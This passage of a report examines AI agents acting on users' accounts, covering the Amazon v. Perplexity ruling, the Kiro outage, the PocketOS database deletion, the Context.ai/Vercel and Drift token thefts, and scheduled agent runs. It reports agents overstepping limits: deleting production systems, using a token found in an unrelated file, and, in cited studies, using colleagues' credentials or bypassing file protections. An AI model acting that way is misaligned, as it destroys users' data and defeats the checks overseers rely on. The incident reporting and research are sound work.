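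The post also defends Comet's use of Chrome's user-agent string. Websites often disable features for browsers they don't recognise, so browsers imitate one another. Chrome's own string contains the names of Mozilla and Safari. This explains why a new browser would identify itself as Chrome, but it doesn't address Amazon's request for a sign that software was acting in place of the customer. Without that sign, Amazon can't easily set a lower spending limit for agents, and a faulty agent could get its user locked out, as Charlie's agent did at the database of academic papers.

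Several civil liberties groups backed Perplexity. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had filed a brief with Mozilla and others, welcomed the ruling, saying it was right about both the law and the technology because users operate the tool. The American Civil Liberties Union joined the brief described in the Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026), which warned that Amazon's reading would discourage journalists and researchers. Reporters also use software to collect information from websites, sometimes against the owners' wishes, and under that reading a letter from the owner could expose them to criminal charges.

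Amazon described its injunction as narrow because it covered only password-protected parts of the site, and noted that courts have long issued orders against trespassers, according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to uphold 'narrow injunction' against Perplexity* (2026). The law professor Eric Goldman took Amazon's argument seriously in comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. Amazon had stated its wishes clearly, and website owners need some power to turn visitors away, if only to stop attacks. But Goldman also expected owners to claim more of that power than they need, and ordinary people can't check the terms of every site they visit.

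If websites can refuse any agent that identifies itself, they can protect their advertising from software that serves the customer better. But if agents never have to identify themselves, a website can't respond to an agent's mistakes without treating them as the customer's. The ruling doesn't require agents to identify themselves, and makers have little reason to identify their agents voluntarily if websites would then block them.

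### Standing instructions

The judges had in mind a user who directs the assistant to find something on Amazon. Suppose instead that on Monday a customer, Dana, tells an agent to buy a particular lens on Amazon if the price falls below $400. The price falls at 3 a.m. on Thursday, and the agent buys the lens while she is asleep. The court's reasoning seems to extend fairly easily to this case. Dana chose the shop, the product and the condition, and the word "access" doesn't require her to be awake. The agent is doing what she decided in advance, like the home hub that starts the coffee every weekday.

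Now suppose Dana gives the agent a budget of $2,000 to equip her for a photography trip and leaves it to work for four days. It decides she needs a lens, compares a dozen shops, chooses Amazon, which she never mentioned, and logs in to her account there. The agent uses her login and perhaps her computer, so she could still count as the person who accessed the site. It's harder to say she did so intentionally, as the CFAA requires.

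Perplexity had argued that any intent to enter protected pages belonged to the user, because the assistant acted only at the user's direction. The argument is convincing when the user names the shop, but less so when the agent has made fifty decisions since the last instruction. One of the appeals judges, John Hinderaker, asked at the hearing whether an AI agent ever has intent. If it doesn't, and neither Dana nor the company intended this particular visit, perhaps nobody has intentionally accessed the site. That result is acceptable under a criminal law, where it means only that no one has committed the offence.

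A court might instead decide that the company had accessed the site. Cooley reads the opinion as leaving room for a different result if the agent is more autonomous or its maker's servers contact the website directly, as does Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026). Ropes & Gray also suggests that the analysis may shift as agents need less direction. This is a prediction by lawyers, and no court has yet decided such a case. By the court's own reasoning, even a very capable agent is not a person under the statute, so greater autonomy could only shift responsibility among the people and companies around it.

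Where the browser runs may matter sooner than how autonomous the agent is. Dana's laptop can't buy anything while it is switched off, so a company that wants its agent to work through the night will often run the browser on its own servers, as OpenAI did with Operator. The company's computers then contact Amazon directly, and the fact that protected Perplexity no longer applies. Amazon could argue that its case was much closer to *Power Ventures*, in which a letter from the website was enough to end a company's authorisation. Whether a purchase is lawful might then depend on whether the browser runs on Dana's laptop or in a data centre, even if the account and the instruction are the same.

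When a user is away for a long time, it is also harder to tell her that a website doesn't allow the agent. When Amazon blocked Muse, customers saw a message saying that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" broke Amazon's conditions of use. A customer at her screen can read this and stop the agent, but during an unattended run, only the agent may see it. If the agent closes the message and tries another route, it may cause the customer to break a rule she doesn't know about.

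### Contract terms and the cost of a mistake

In a footnote, the appeals judges wrote that their ruling did not prevent Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service for users. They did not decide whether any particular term was valid or whether anyone had broken one. Lawyers have since inferred that websites will rely more on contracts, and Amazon's amended complaint suggests they are right.

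A contract claim can succeed even when a hacking claim fails. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit held in 2022 that collecting public data from a website was not access "without authorization". But the district court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, according to Ropes & Gray. The dispute ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

Amazon's position is more awkward because its conditions of use are an agreement with its customers. It would have to show that Perplexity had also agreed to them to win a contract claim against the company. It could also try a related claim, such as interference with its customers' contracts, which WSGR list among the possibilities the court left open. Amazon could more easily enforce its terms against the customers. Goldman asked where the ruling leaves them, since if the user is the one accessing the site,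 Amazon could hold the user to its terms. Amazon is unlikely to want to sue its shoppers, but it could close their accounts.

The ruling also doesn't settle who pays when an agent orders ten lenses instead of one. The judges said they were not deciding whether Perplexity could avoid liability for the assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims, which are claims for harm outside a contract. Accessing a website is different from agreeing to every purchase made there, so a court could treat Dana as the person who accessed the site and still let her recover the cost of the nine unwanted lenses from the agent's maker. However, *Agentic AI*, by the law firm Bristows, warns that customers may have very little recourse against AI suppliers under their contracts.

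Dana would also need to show that the agent made the mistake. Amazon's records might show only an order placed from her account in what looked like Chrome. Perplexity's servers receive the screenshots and send the instructions, so Perplexity may have much better evidence if it keeps them. But it also has a reason to say that she asked for the wrong thing. Amazon took a similar position when it attributed an incident involving its own coding agent, Kiro, to user error.

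## Amazon's Kiro: a coding agent with an engineer's permissions

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon launched in July 2025. It turns a programmer's request into a detailed specification and then into code, and it can also change running systems. Amazon sells Kiro to customers and uses it internally, and its managers have set a goal of 80% weekly use, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

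In December 2025, an engineer at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, was using Kiro with more permissions than expected. Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, stopped working in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times reported the outage in February 2026 and linked it to Kiro. Amazon published a rebuttal the next day, blaming user error.

### What Amazon confirmed

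The newspaper's account came largely from unnamed employees and other people familiar with the incident. Four of them described a 13-hour interruption after engineers let Kiro make certain changes, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. They said Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon confirmed the interruption and the excess permissions, but called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* pointed out that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted a production (live) environment.

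| Point | Financial Times report | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
| Kiro's action | Chose to delete and recreate the environment | Neither confirmed nor denied |
| Permissions | Kiro had the same ones as its operator | The engineer's role was broader than expected |
| Second person's approval | Not required in this case | Added peer review for production access afterwards |
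| Second AWS outage | Yes, involving Amazon Q Developer, another coding tool | Denied |

On the last point, Amazon told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in the company, outside AWS.

The harm seems to have been small. Amazon said that no customers had contacted it about the interruption and that its computing, storage and database services had kept running.

### How Kiro got the access

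In AWS, a role is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on. According to the Financial Times, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them that person's permissions. Kiro could therefore change anything the engineer's role could change, including systems nobody had meant the role to reach. AWS normally required a second person to approve such a change, but the engineers could make it without that approval.

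That left Kiro's own prompts as a safeguard. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* reports Amazon's statement that Kiro asks by default before taking any action and that users choose what it may do. Amazon did not say in its statements whether the engineer had approved the deletion or had turned the prompts off, in which case nobody reviewed Kiro's plan before it took effect. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent fix a problem "without intervention", which suggests the prompts were off.

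Engineers often repair a test environment by deleting and recreating it, because that may take less time than finding the fault. In production, though, customers lose the service until the new environment works, so Kiro's plan may have been technically sound but still wrong for Cost Explorer.

### Why the same permissions are riskier for an agent

An agent that uses an engineer's permissions doesn't also have her judgement. She knows which systems customers depend on and whom to ask before touching them, but the permission settings capture very little of this. If she follows the usual procedures, she may never notice that she has more access than she needs. To finish its task, an agent may try commands that she would never consider. If the system doesn't block a command, the agent may have no other sign that it was off limits.

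Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, measured how often coding agents do more than a harmless request authorises. They ran four products through 500 scenarios, for about 7,500 runs. They counted a run as overeager if the agent changed something, or read something sensitive, without authorisation. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to tidy a directory that contains two junk files and the only copy of a live system's credentials. Three of the four products deleted the credentials.

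Three of the products, as tested, let the agent continue without asking and had overeager rates of 5.4% to 27.7%, depending on the product and model. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, had rates of 0.2% to 4.5%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% across products. The products differ in other ways too, so asking may not explain the whole gap. Every scenario contains a trap, so everyday rates are probably lower.

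Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, never overstepped in a set of scenarios where the request spelled out what it could touch. When Qu and colleagues removed only that passage, its rate of overstepping rose to 17.1%. In practice, users rarely list everything that is off limits, and an engineer who doesn't know how broad her own permissions are can't tell an agent which ones to leave unused.

An agent's speed adds to the risk, because it can finish a risky procedure before anyone has read its first command. A person doing the same procedure by hand may notice halfway through that something looks wrong, or a colleague may ask what she is doing.

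### Whose mistake was it?

Amazon argued that a misconfigured role could have caused the same problem with any developer tool, or with no tool at all. Earlier AWS outages support this. King (2017), in *Here's Why Amazon's Cloud Suffered a Meltdown This Week*, reported that a typo had taken down AWS's main storage service, disrupting Slack, Trello and many other products. In October 2025, two months before the Kiro incident, AWS had a much more serious outage that lasted 15 hours. Amazon blamed it on a bug in its automation software.

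People and ordinary software can also do great damage with broad access, and a narrower role could have prevented the Cost Explorer interruption regardless of who or what was using it. But we can't infer from this how likely an engineer working by hand would have been to delete the environment. An ordinary deployment script deletes an environment only if someone has written that step into it, whereas Kiro reportedly came up with the step itself. The 2017 typo was a mistake in entering a command, so better judgement about which command to run would not have prevented it.

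Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures. Qu and colleagues didn't give human engineers the same tasks, so their tests can't settle the question either.

Some critics thought the access was the main problem. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in production, and that with or without AI, they shouldn't have that much access without peer review. Her view largely agrees with Amazon's diagnosis but makes the company responsible, because an individual engineer doesn't usually decide how broad AWS's roles are or which changes need a second approval.

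*2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026) was harsher. Quinn, who advises companies on their AWS bills, accused Amazon of sacrificing its engineers' reputations to protect its AI product. Amazon has a commercial reason to keep Kiro's name out of an outage report. It had also encouraged its staff to use the tool, so "user error" is an incomplete explanation even if the engineer did make a mistake.

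The claim that an agent should never have had this access is convincing for deletion in production, which few tasks require, but less convincing for production work as a whole. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how the team that runs Kiro's servers uses an agent to investigate alarms. The agent connects to AWS accounts with read-only permissions. When an alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, the agent posted a diagnosis in less than 14 minutes, and the engineer on call decided what to do.

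Reading accounts for 96.9% of this agent's tool calls, so the restriction blocks little of its work. With read-only credentials, it couldn't delete an environment even if it judged that necessary. But someone still has to be on call to approve the repair, and an agent that fixes faults needs more access than one that investigates them. Somarouthu was writing on Kiro's own site and had good reason to choose a successful example.

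### Peer review

After the December incident, Amazon introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for production access. Two-person approval means that whoever wants to make a risky change can't also approve it. This guards against human mistakes as well as an agent's, so the new rule fits Amazon's account of the cause. It also suggests that the old procedure relied too heavily on one engineer.

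The Stack noted that Amazon did not explain who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent. A peer who approves only the engineer's request for access that afternoon may never see Kiro's plan, and so may not get the chance to ask why it involves deleting a live service. For a long task, the reviewer would have to check each risky step or approve a plan that the agent might later change.

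Peer review also takes other engineers' time. Quinn pointed out that Amazon was relying on human reviewers after laying off thousands of employees. People also don't always review their own agents' work. In a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells a code-checking tool, 96% didn't trust that AI-written code worked correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to their project. A second reviewer may be more independent than the agent's user but will usually know less about the task.

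A person can also carry out an agent's mistake. After several outages on Amazon's shopping site in March 2026, Amazon said that one involved an engineer who had followed bad advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. Fortune (2026) reported that internal documents had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in the incidents. Amazon said that none of the outages involved AI-written code and denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

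Amazon has since made it easier to leave Kiro working alone. In August 2026 it released Kiro Crew, an open-source system that runs several Kiro agents on jobs such as incident investigation and software migrations "without active supervision", according to InfoQ's *AWS Open Sources Kiro Crew for Asynchronous Coding Agents* (2026). When nobody is watching, a permission check or a required approval may be the only thing that stops a mistake.

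### PocketOS: a token the agent found

Kiro got its permissions from its operator. In April 2026, another coding agent used a token that nobody had given it for the task and deleted the production data of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, and its hosting company, Railway, each published an account of the incident.

The agent was Cursor, a coding product, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On Friday 24 April it was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It looked for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed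 deletions. The agent used it to send Railway a single request, which deleted the production database in nine seconds.

Railway confirmed the main facts. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab wrote that the agent had found the token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. The token gave access to everything in the account. Railway's system accepted the request because the token was valid, and would have accepted the same request from a programmer's script or a thief.

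Crane and Abdelwahab disagreed about whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offered tokens limited to a single project or environment, though he admitted that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. A token limited to staging would have protected the production data. But those limits restrict where a token works, not what it can do, and Crane had wanted one that could only change domains. Railway did offer finer permissions through OAuth, for outside applications acting on a user's behalf.

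On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental firms to collect their cars, but the firms had no record of their bookings. The deletion had also made recent backups unavailable, so PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. Tom's Hardware later quoted a 27 April message from Crane saying that Railway had recovered the data.

Crane had given the agent explicit safety rules, and Cursor advertised protections against destructive commands, but neither prevented the deletion. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what led to its action, but a wrong guess fits the known facts. Abdelwahab observed that a person knows production and staging mean different things even when an API treats them the same. An agent may miss that difference and, after a mistake, keep going where a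 person would stop and ask for help.

Crane wanted destructive actions to require a confirmation that an agent couldn't complete itself. One of his suggestions was typing the volume's name, but an agent could easily do that. A text message to the owner's phone would work better, as long as the agent couldn't read it. Railway chose to delay deletion instead. Its dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, and after the incident the company extended this to deletions requested through its API. The delay protects the data even when the user is away, as long as someone notices the deletion within two days.

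In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tested how often agents use credentials they come across. They continued 100 real coding sessions, with an AI model simulating the user and the computer's responses. The simulated user asked the agent to submit some code for review. The agent's own credential failed, but a named colleague's working credential was in a nearby file. Each of the three models tested used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of its 100 sessions. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so most often, though a difference of a few sessions could be chance.

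These rates apply only when an agent's own access fails and it can use someone else's credential. That situation may be common on a programmer's laptop, and a long task gives the agent more chances to encounter it. In a separate test with protected files, two of the models stopped bypassing the protection completely when written instructions explicitly prohibited it, but Kimi K3 kept bypassing it.

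An agent that uses a colleague's credential could also defeat two-person approval. It could propose a change as the engineer and approve it as the colleague, and the record would show that two people had agreed.

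## Context.ai and Vercel: a stored token in the wrong hands

The agent that deleted PocketOS's data found its token on a programmer's machine. Many AI products keep their users' tokens on the provider's servers instead, where one intruder may be able to take hundreds of them. In March 2026 someone broke into the servers of Context.ai, a small company that makes AI agents, and probably copied some of its users' tokens. One token gave access to the work account of an employee at Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies. From there the intruder reached credentials that customers had stored with Vercel.

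### From Context.ai to Vercel's customers

In June 2025, Context.ai released its AI Office Suite, a consumer product whose agents helped users build documents, spreadsheets and presentations and could also act in their other applications. Vercel was not a customer, but according to *Security Update* (2026), a statement Context.ai published on 19 April, at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions.

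Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* (2026) describes how a Context.ai employee searched for and downloaded cheats for the game Roblox. In February, Lumma Stealer, a program that copies saved logins, infected the employee's computer and took Google Workspace credentials, along with keys and logins for several developer tools. Hudson Rock, which sells data about such thefts, had no record of any other infection at Context.ai and called the infection's link to the breach "highly probable". That link is an inference, and Context.ai did not say in its statement how the intruder got in.

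In March, Context.ai found the intruder in its AWS environment. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to investigate, told one customer, and shut down the environment and the consumer product. It learned only in April, with information from Vercel, that the intruder had "also likely compromised OAuth tokens" belonging to some users.

Vercel's bulletin (2026) says the attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to enter the employee's Vercel account, and then moved into an internal Vercel environment. Vercel has not explained exactly how the attacker got from the Google account to the Vercel one. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) suggests three possible routes: a shared company login, credentials found in the employee's mail or files, or another connected tool.

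Inside Vercel, the attacker listed and decrypted environment variables that customers had not marked as sensitive. Environment variables are settings that an application reads when it runs, and they often include database passwords and API keys. Marking a variable as sensitive stopped anyone from reading its value back, but Trend Micro notes that this option was off by default. Vercel has since made new variables sensitive by default, according to Arcade (2026), which sells software for connecting agents to other services.

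Vercel first identified a "limited subset" of affected customers and later found a small number of others. It told customers to replace any credential they had not marked as sensitive, and warned that deleting a project would not be enough, because a stolen database password would still work. One customer said that OpenAI had warned him on 10 April, nine days before Vercel disclosed the breach, about a leaked key that he had stored only in Vercel. Trend Micro notes that this single report doesn't prove that Vercel knew about the breach at the time. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October.

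The attacker's identity is disputed. Someone using the name ShinyHunters, a well-known hacking group, claimed responsibility and offered data for sale, and Hudson Rock accepted the name. CyberScoop's *Vercel’s security breach started with malware disguised as Roblox cheats* quotes a Google analyst, Austin Larsen, who thought the seller was "likely an imposter". According to Computing's *Vercel breach linked to third-party tool as hackers claim data theft*, the group reportedly denied involvement and nobody had verified the data. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, strongly suspected AI had helped the attackers, because they moved quickly and knew Vercel's systems well. Speed is weak evidence for this, since an ordinary script can also list variables much faster than a person.

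### Why the tokens were on a server

An agent that works while its user is away has to renew its access without the user's help, so the product needs a refresh token. The product has to store that token where the agent can use it even when the user's laptop is closed, usually on the provider's servers.

Such a store is hard to protect because the product must send the original tokens to the mail service. It can't keep only scrambled versions, as a website can with passwords, which it only needs to check for a match. Encrypting the tokens helps if a thief gets only a copy of the database. But the running product has to be able to decrypt them, so an intruder who controls the product can usually decrypt them too. Arcade infers that Context.ai either hadn't encrypted the stolen tokens or had kept the decryption key within the intruder's reach.

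The store's value to an attacker also goes beyond the company's own data. Vercel warned that the theft could affect hundreds of Context.ai's users across many organisations. An attacker who would struggle to break into each organisation directly only had to get past one small company's defences.

Larger providers can have the same problem. Mittwald, a German web host, ran an MCP server that let customers manage their websites through an AI assistant. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) reports that an intruder exploited a weakness in the server to obtain users' session tokens and broke into 56 customer projects.

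### Why the login checks didn't stop the thief

Employers often require a second login factor, such as a code from a phone, so that a stolen password isn't enough to get in. The check happens at login, before the consent screen appears. Once the user agrees, Google issues the application tokens as proof that somebody logged in and gave permission, and it doesn't repeat the check each time the application uses them.

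These are bearer tokens, so whoever holds the string gets the access, according to WorkOS's *DPoP (RFC 9449) explained* (2026). Trend Micro adds that such grants survive a password change, so an employee who changes their password after a security scare may leave the thief's access intact. A product that runs on a server normally also has to present its own secret to redeem a refresh token, but this is little help after a break-in because the product usually keeps that secret on the same servers as the tokens.

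The "Allow All" consent determined how much the attacker could do with the token. A token that could only create documents would have been little use for reading the employee's mail. In *What the Vercel / Context.ai Incident Means for You*, Agarwal (2026) explains that the employee granted every Google Workspace permission the product requested. Trend Micro thinks this gave the attacker access to the employee's email, files and calendar. Each could contain credentials or describe Vercel's internal systems.

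The two companies blamed each other. Context.ai said Vercel's settings appeared to have let an employee grant such broad permissions. Rauch said the employee "got compromised via the breach" of Context.ai, The Stack reported. Both explanations are plausible. Context.ai asked for the permissions and then lost the tokens, and Vercel apparently left the decision to an employee who had no practical way to judge how well Context.ai protected its servers.

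### The Drift theft

In August 2025, seven months before the break-in at Context.ai, an attacker obtained tokens from Drift, an AI chat agent owned by the sales software company Salesloft. Many businesses had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep records of customers, sales and support requests. The attacker used the tokens to export those records, affecting far more organisations than the Context.ai break-in did.

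*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report from Google's security teams, dates the thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attacker first counted the records of each type, then retrieved users' names, email addresses and phone numbers. The attacker also requested up to 10,000 support cases at a time, then searched the stolen data for passwords, AWS keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Support cases can contain such credentials because people sometimes paste them into requests for help.

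Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, some of which may not have lost any data. CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* also put the number in the hundreds.

The attacker had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Those tokens worked only for accounts connected to Drift, so the attacker could not use them to read mail in a company's other accounts. The Vercel attacker got further, perhaps because the employee's account contained something that gave access to the next system.

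On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active Drift token for Salesforce. Salesloft then believed customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. Eight days later, Google advised all Drift customers to treat any token connected to the product as potentially compromised. Revoking Drift's tokens also did not invalidate the passwords and keys in the exported records, so customers had to find and replace those themselves.

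A stolen token looks the same as it did in its owner's hands, but the request that carries it may look different. Arcade writes that a service can't distinguish a stolen token from a legitimate session, yet Google's list of warning signs for the Drift theft includes addresses from Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and a program identified as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0". A service that accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's own servers would have refused the requests that came through Tor, though an intruder could still get through by sending requests from inside those servers.

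### Approval, scopes and expiry

The Vercel employee could connect Context.ai to a work account without an administrator's approval. Google Workspace lets administrators restrict which outside applications employees can connect, and Arcade concludes from Context.ai's account that Vercel had no such restriction. If Vercel had required approval, the sign-up would have stopped at the consent screen until an administrator reviewed it. Administrators at other organisations can also search for Context.ai's application, using the identifier Vercel published, to see whether any of their own users have connected it.

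Trend Micro recommends treating each connected application as a supplier, reviewing it before use and regularly afterwards. These reviews take away some of the convenience that made borrowed credentials popular. An employee who has to wait two weeks for approval may copy the files to a personal account and connect the agent there, where the employer can't see it. Reviewers also can't predict which supplier an attacker will break into. The businesses that lost data through Drift were using it for ordinary sales work, so many of them would probably have approved it after a review.

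Narrower scopes reduce the damage even when the reviewer chooses badly. Arcade's product requests permissions separately for each tool, so a tool that sends email gets permission to send but not to read the whole mailbox. A thief with only that token could send messages in the user's name but couldn't search old mail for passwords. The benefit shrinks as users connect more tools, because someone who breaks into the store may take all the tokens. Arcade, which sells this arrangement, concedes that it doesn't make its own systems invincible. A company can also run the agent on its own servers, so that a break-in at the provider doesn't expose its tokens, but it then has to defend the store itself. Context.ai's enterprise product worked this way, and Context.ai said the incident did not affect it.

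Expiry helps most with forgotten connections. If a user tries a product once and never returns, an unused grant that lapses after a month leaves nothing for a later thief to use. Expiry is less effective against a thief who takes the refresh token while the connection is active. Larsen and colleagues recommend shorter session timeouts in Salesforce to limit how long a stolen session lasts, but long agent tasks need to renew their access, and a thief can often renew it the same way.

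Some authorization servers issue a new refresh token each time the application uses the old one. If the thief and the product both try the same token, the server detects the second attempt and can cancel the grant. But Context.ai's product was no longer running after March, so it would not have made that second attempt.

A provider that finds an intruder can also revoke every token it holds, without waiting for evidence that any were taken. This usually forces all its users to reconnect and stops any agents at work. For Context.ai the disruption would have been small, since it was shutting the product down anyway. Its statement describes closing the servers in March, which wouldn't cancel tokens already copied from them, but doesn't mention revoking the tokens at that time.

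### Tokens tied to a key

A more technical remedy makes a copied token useless on its own. The standard for this, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), dates from September 2023. The application creates a pair of matching keys, a private one that it keeps secret and a public one that anyone may see. It then uses them as follows:

1. When the application asks for an access token, it signs a short message with its private key. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token.
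2. With every later request, the application sends the token and a newly signed message that states the time and the address it is contacting.
3. The service checks that the signature matches the key named in the token, and refuses the request if it doesn't.

Someone who finds such a token in a log file can't sign the message, so the service rejects the request. According to the standard, *RFC 9449*, stolen tokens alone are unusable if nobody can extract the private key. But an intruder on the server may find the key next to the token.

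Even a key that nobody can copy doesn't protect the user from an intruder who controls the software that signs with it. *DPoP Attacker Model* describes this problem in a web page. An attacker who gets code running in the page can use the token without stealing it, and the only likely defence is to keep the code out. Similarly, on a server, a provider can keep its private key in a separate device that signs messages and never releases the key, but the device has to sign whatever the agent product sends it, including requests from an intruder who controls the product.

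| What the intruder has | Ordinary access token | Key-bound access token |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the token only | Works from any computer | Useless |
| Copies of the token and the private key | Works from any computer | Works from any computer |
| Control of the server, with a key that can't be copied | Works from any computer | Works only through that server |

Key binding still helps in the last case, because the intruder loses access when the provider shuts the server down. With such keys, Context.ai's shutdown in March would have cut off the intruder even though the company didn't yet know about the theft. The shutdown might still have come too late for Vercel, since Trend Micro dates the first use of the stolen token to the same month.

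The refresh token needs similar protection. A thief who has both the refresh token and the secret that the product uses to identify itself may be able to request new access tokens tied to the thief's own key. Key binding also works only where the service supports it. An agent product that connects to thirty services can't impose it on them, and a thief can still use stolen tokens at any service that accepts them without key binding.

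### How much of this is about AI?

Neither theft required an attack on an AI model, such as a prompt injection, because the intruders used the tokens directly. A model that resisted every hostile instruction would not have protected Vercel or Drift's customers. Arcade calls the AI part of the Vercel breach "incidental" and compares the breach with incidents in 2022 and 2023 involving Heroku, Travis CI and CircleCI, which all provide tools for building or running software.

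Similar thefts also happen through products that aren't agents. In April 2026, attackers reached data about 119,000 users of the video site Vimeo through Anodot, an analytics provider, according to ThaiCERT's *Vimeo Confirms Data Breach Affecting 119,000 Users* (2026). Like an agent, an analytics service needs ongoing access to its customers' data, and an attacker can abuse that access in much the same way.

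Agents make the stored tokens more valuable, mainly because they need wider permissions. A calendar tool can ask for access to the calendar alone, but the maker of a general assistant doesn't know whether a user will want it to send an email, edit a spreadsheet or post in a work chat, so the maker tends to request permission for all of these at the start. Arcade considers these broad requests the main thing AI adds to an old problem. The Vercel employee could have granted the same permissions to an ordinary application, but few would have had a reason to request them.

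Arghire (2026), in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, reported in November that attackers were also stealing access tokens for AI services to use models at the victims' expense. That kind of theft may cost the owner only money, but a token taken from an agent's store can give the thief access to the owner's email.

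## Unattended runs: work that continues after the user logs off

Context.ai stored its users' tokens so that its agents could work while nobody was at the keyboard. Larger companies now sell this as a feature. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* (2026) describes the launch of routines, which are saved jobs that run on Anthropic's servers, so the user's laptop can be closed. Anthropic has since renamed them scheduled tasks. The user writes a prompt and picks code repositories and connectors (links to services such as Slack). The user also chooses whether a run starts at a set time, on a request from another program, or after an event on GitHub, where many programmers store their code.

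OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* describes tasks that can run as often as once an hour, or start when an email, a Slack message or a code change arrives. A user's event-triggered tasks can run up to 720 times a day in total. An outsider may be able to start a run by emailing the user, and the email may contain a prompt injection.

### Whose accounts the agent uses

A scheduled task in Claude Code belongs to one person and uses the accounts that person has linked. Anthropic says that whatever the task does through these accounts "appears as you". Code changes carry the user's GitHub name, and Slack messages come from the user's Slack account. A colleague who receives a message at 3 a.m. may think the user was awake and wrote it, unless the service also shows that an agent was involved.

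A new task includes all the user's connectors unless the user removes some, and the agent can use them to make changes as well as to read. The agent also inherits the user's exemptions. For example, GitHub lets a team protect important branches (separate lines of work on the same code) against direct changes, but if the user can bypass that protection, so can the agent. In July, Anthropic limited the agent to branches whose names began with "claude/", unless the user lifted the limit. By November, the agent could send work to another branch if the prompt told it to, with no other change needed, and Anthropic referred users to GitHub's own rules.

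Anthropic has the agent treat the saved prompt as its assignment, but not as the user's approval for any particular action during the run, because the prompt shows only that someone with access to the account saved it earlier. When another program starts a run, the text it sends reaches the agent labeled as untrusted.

ChatGPT's tasks work through the user's connected apps in much the same way. For websites, OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a browser that runs on a remote computer and keeps working after the user leaves. It has none of the cookies or saved passwords from the user's own browser, so the agent can reach only the accounts the user has signed in to from the remote browser. The user types the password into a form that the model can't see. The login then stays available for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it. Because the requests come from a remote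 computer, OpenAI may not be able to use the argument that protected Perplexity against Amazon.

A standing task can also start without the user asking for it. For example, connecting a bank account to ChatGPT's finance feature may automatically create a weekly update, which the user can pause or delete.

When a connection expires, the products mostly wait. If the GitHub connection has lapsed when a Claude task is due, Anthropic skips the task's runs for up to 72 hours and then turns the task off. Other failures are easier to miss, because Anthropic marks a run as "Succeeded" if the session ended without an error, even if a connector was missing and the agent couldn't do the work. The user has to open the transcript to find out whether the work was done.

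### A 30-hour run

Suppose Helen, who works in a company's finance department, gives an agent a 30-hour job at 9:00 on Monday. The agent has to compare a year of supplier invoices with the payments made, write a report, and email suppliers about any differences. It uses her work account for files and email.

If each access token lasts an hour, the agent gets one at the start and renews it 29 times, the last time at 14:00 on Tuesday. Microsoft's tokens last a random 60 to 90 minutes, with an average of 75, according to *Lifetime Validation Expired*, a forum post that quotes Microsoft's documentation. The same run would then take between 19 and 29 renewals.

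The refresh token has to last for the whole run. Microsoft sets its lifetime at 90 days by default, or 24 hours for single-page apps, which run mostly inside a browser tab. An agent built as a single-page app would lose access at 9:00 on Tuesday, six hours before Helen's job was done. Google relies more on events and inactivity than on a fixed lifetime. Unified.to's *Why Google OAuth Returns* (2026) lists the reasons a Google refresh token can stop working, including six months without use and the user revoking it.

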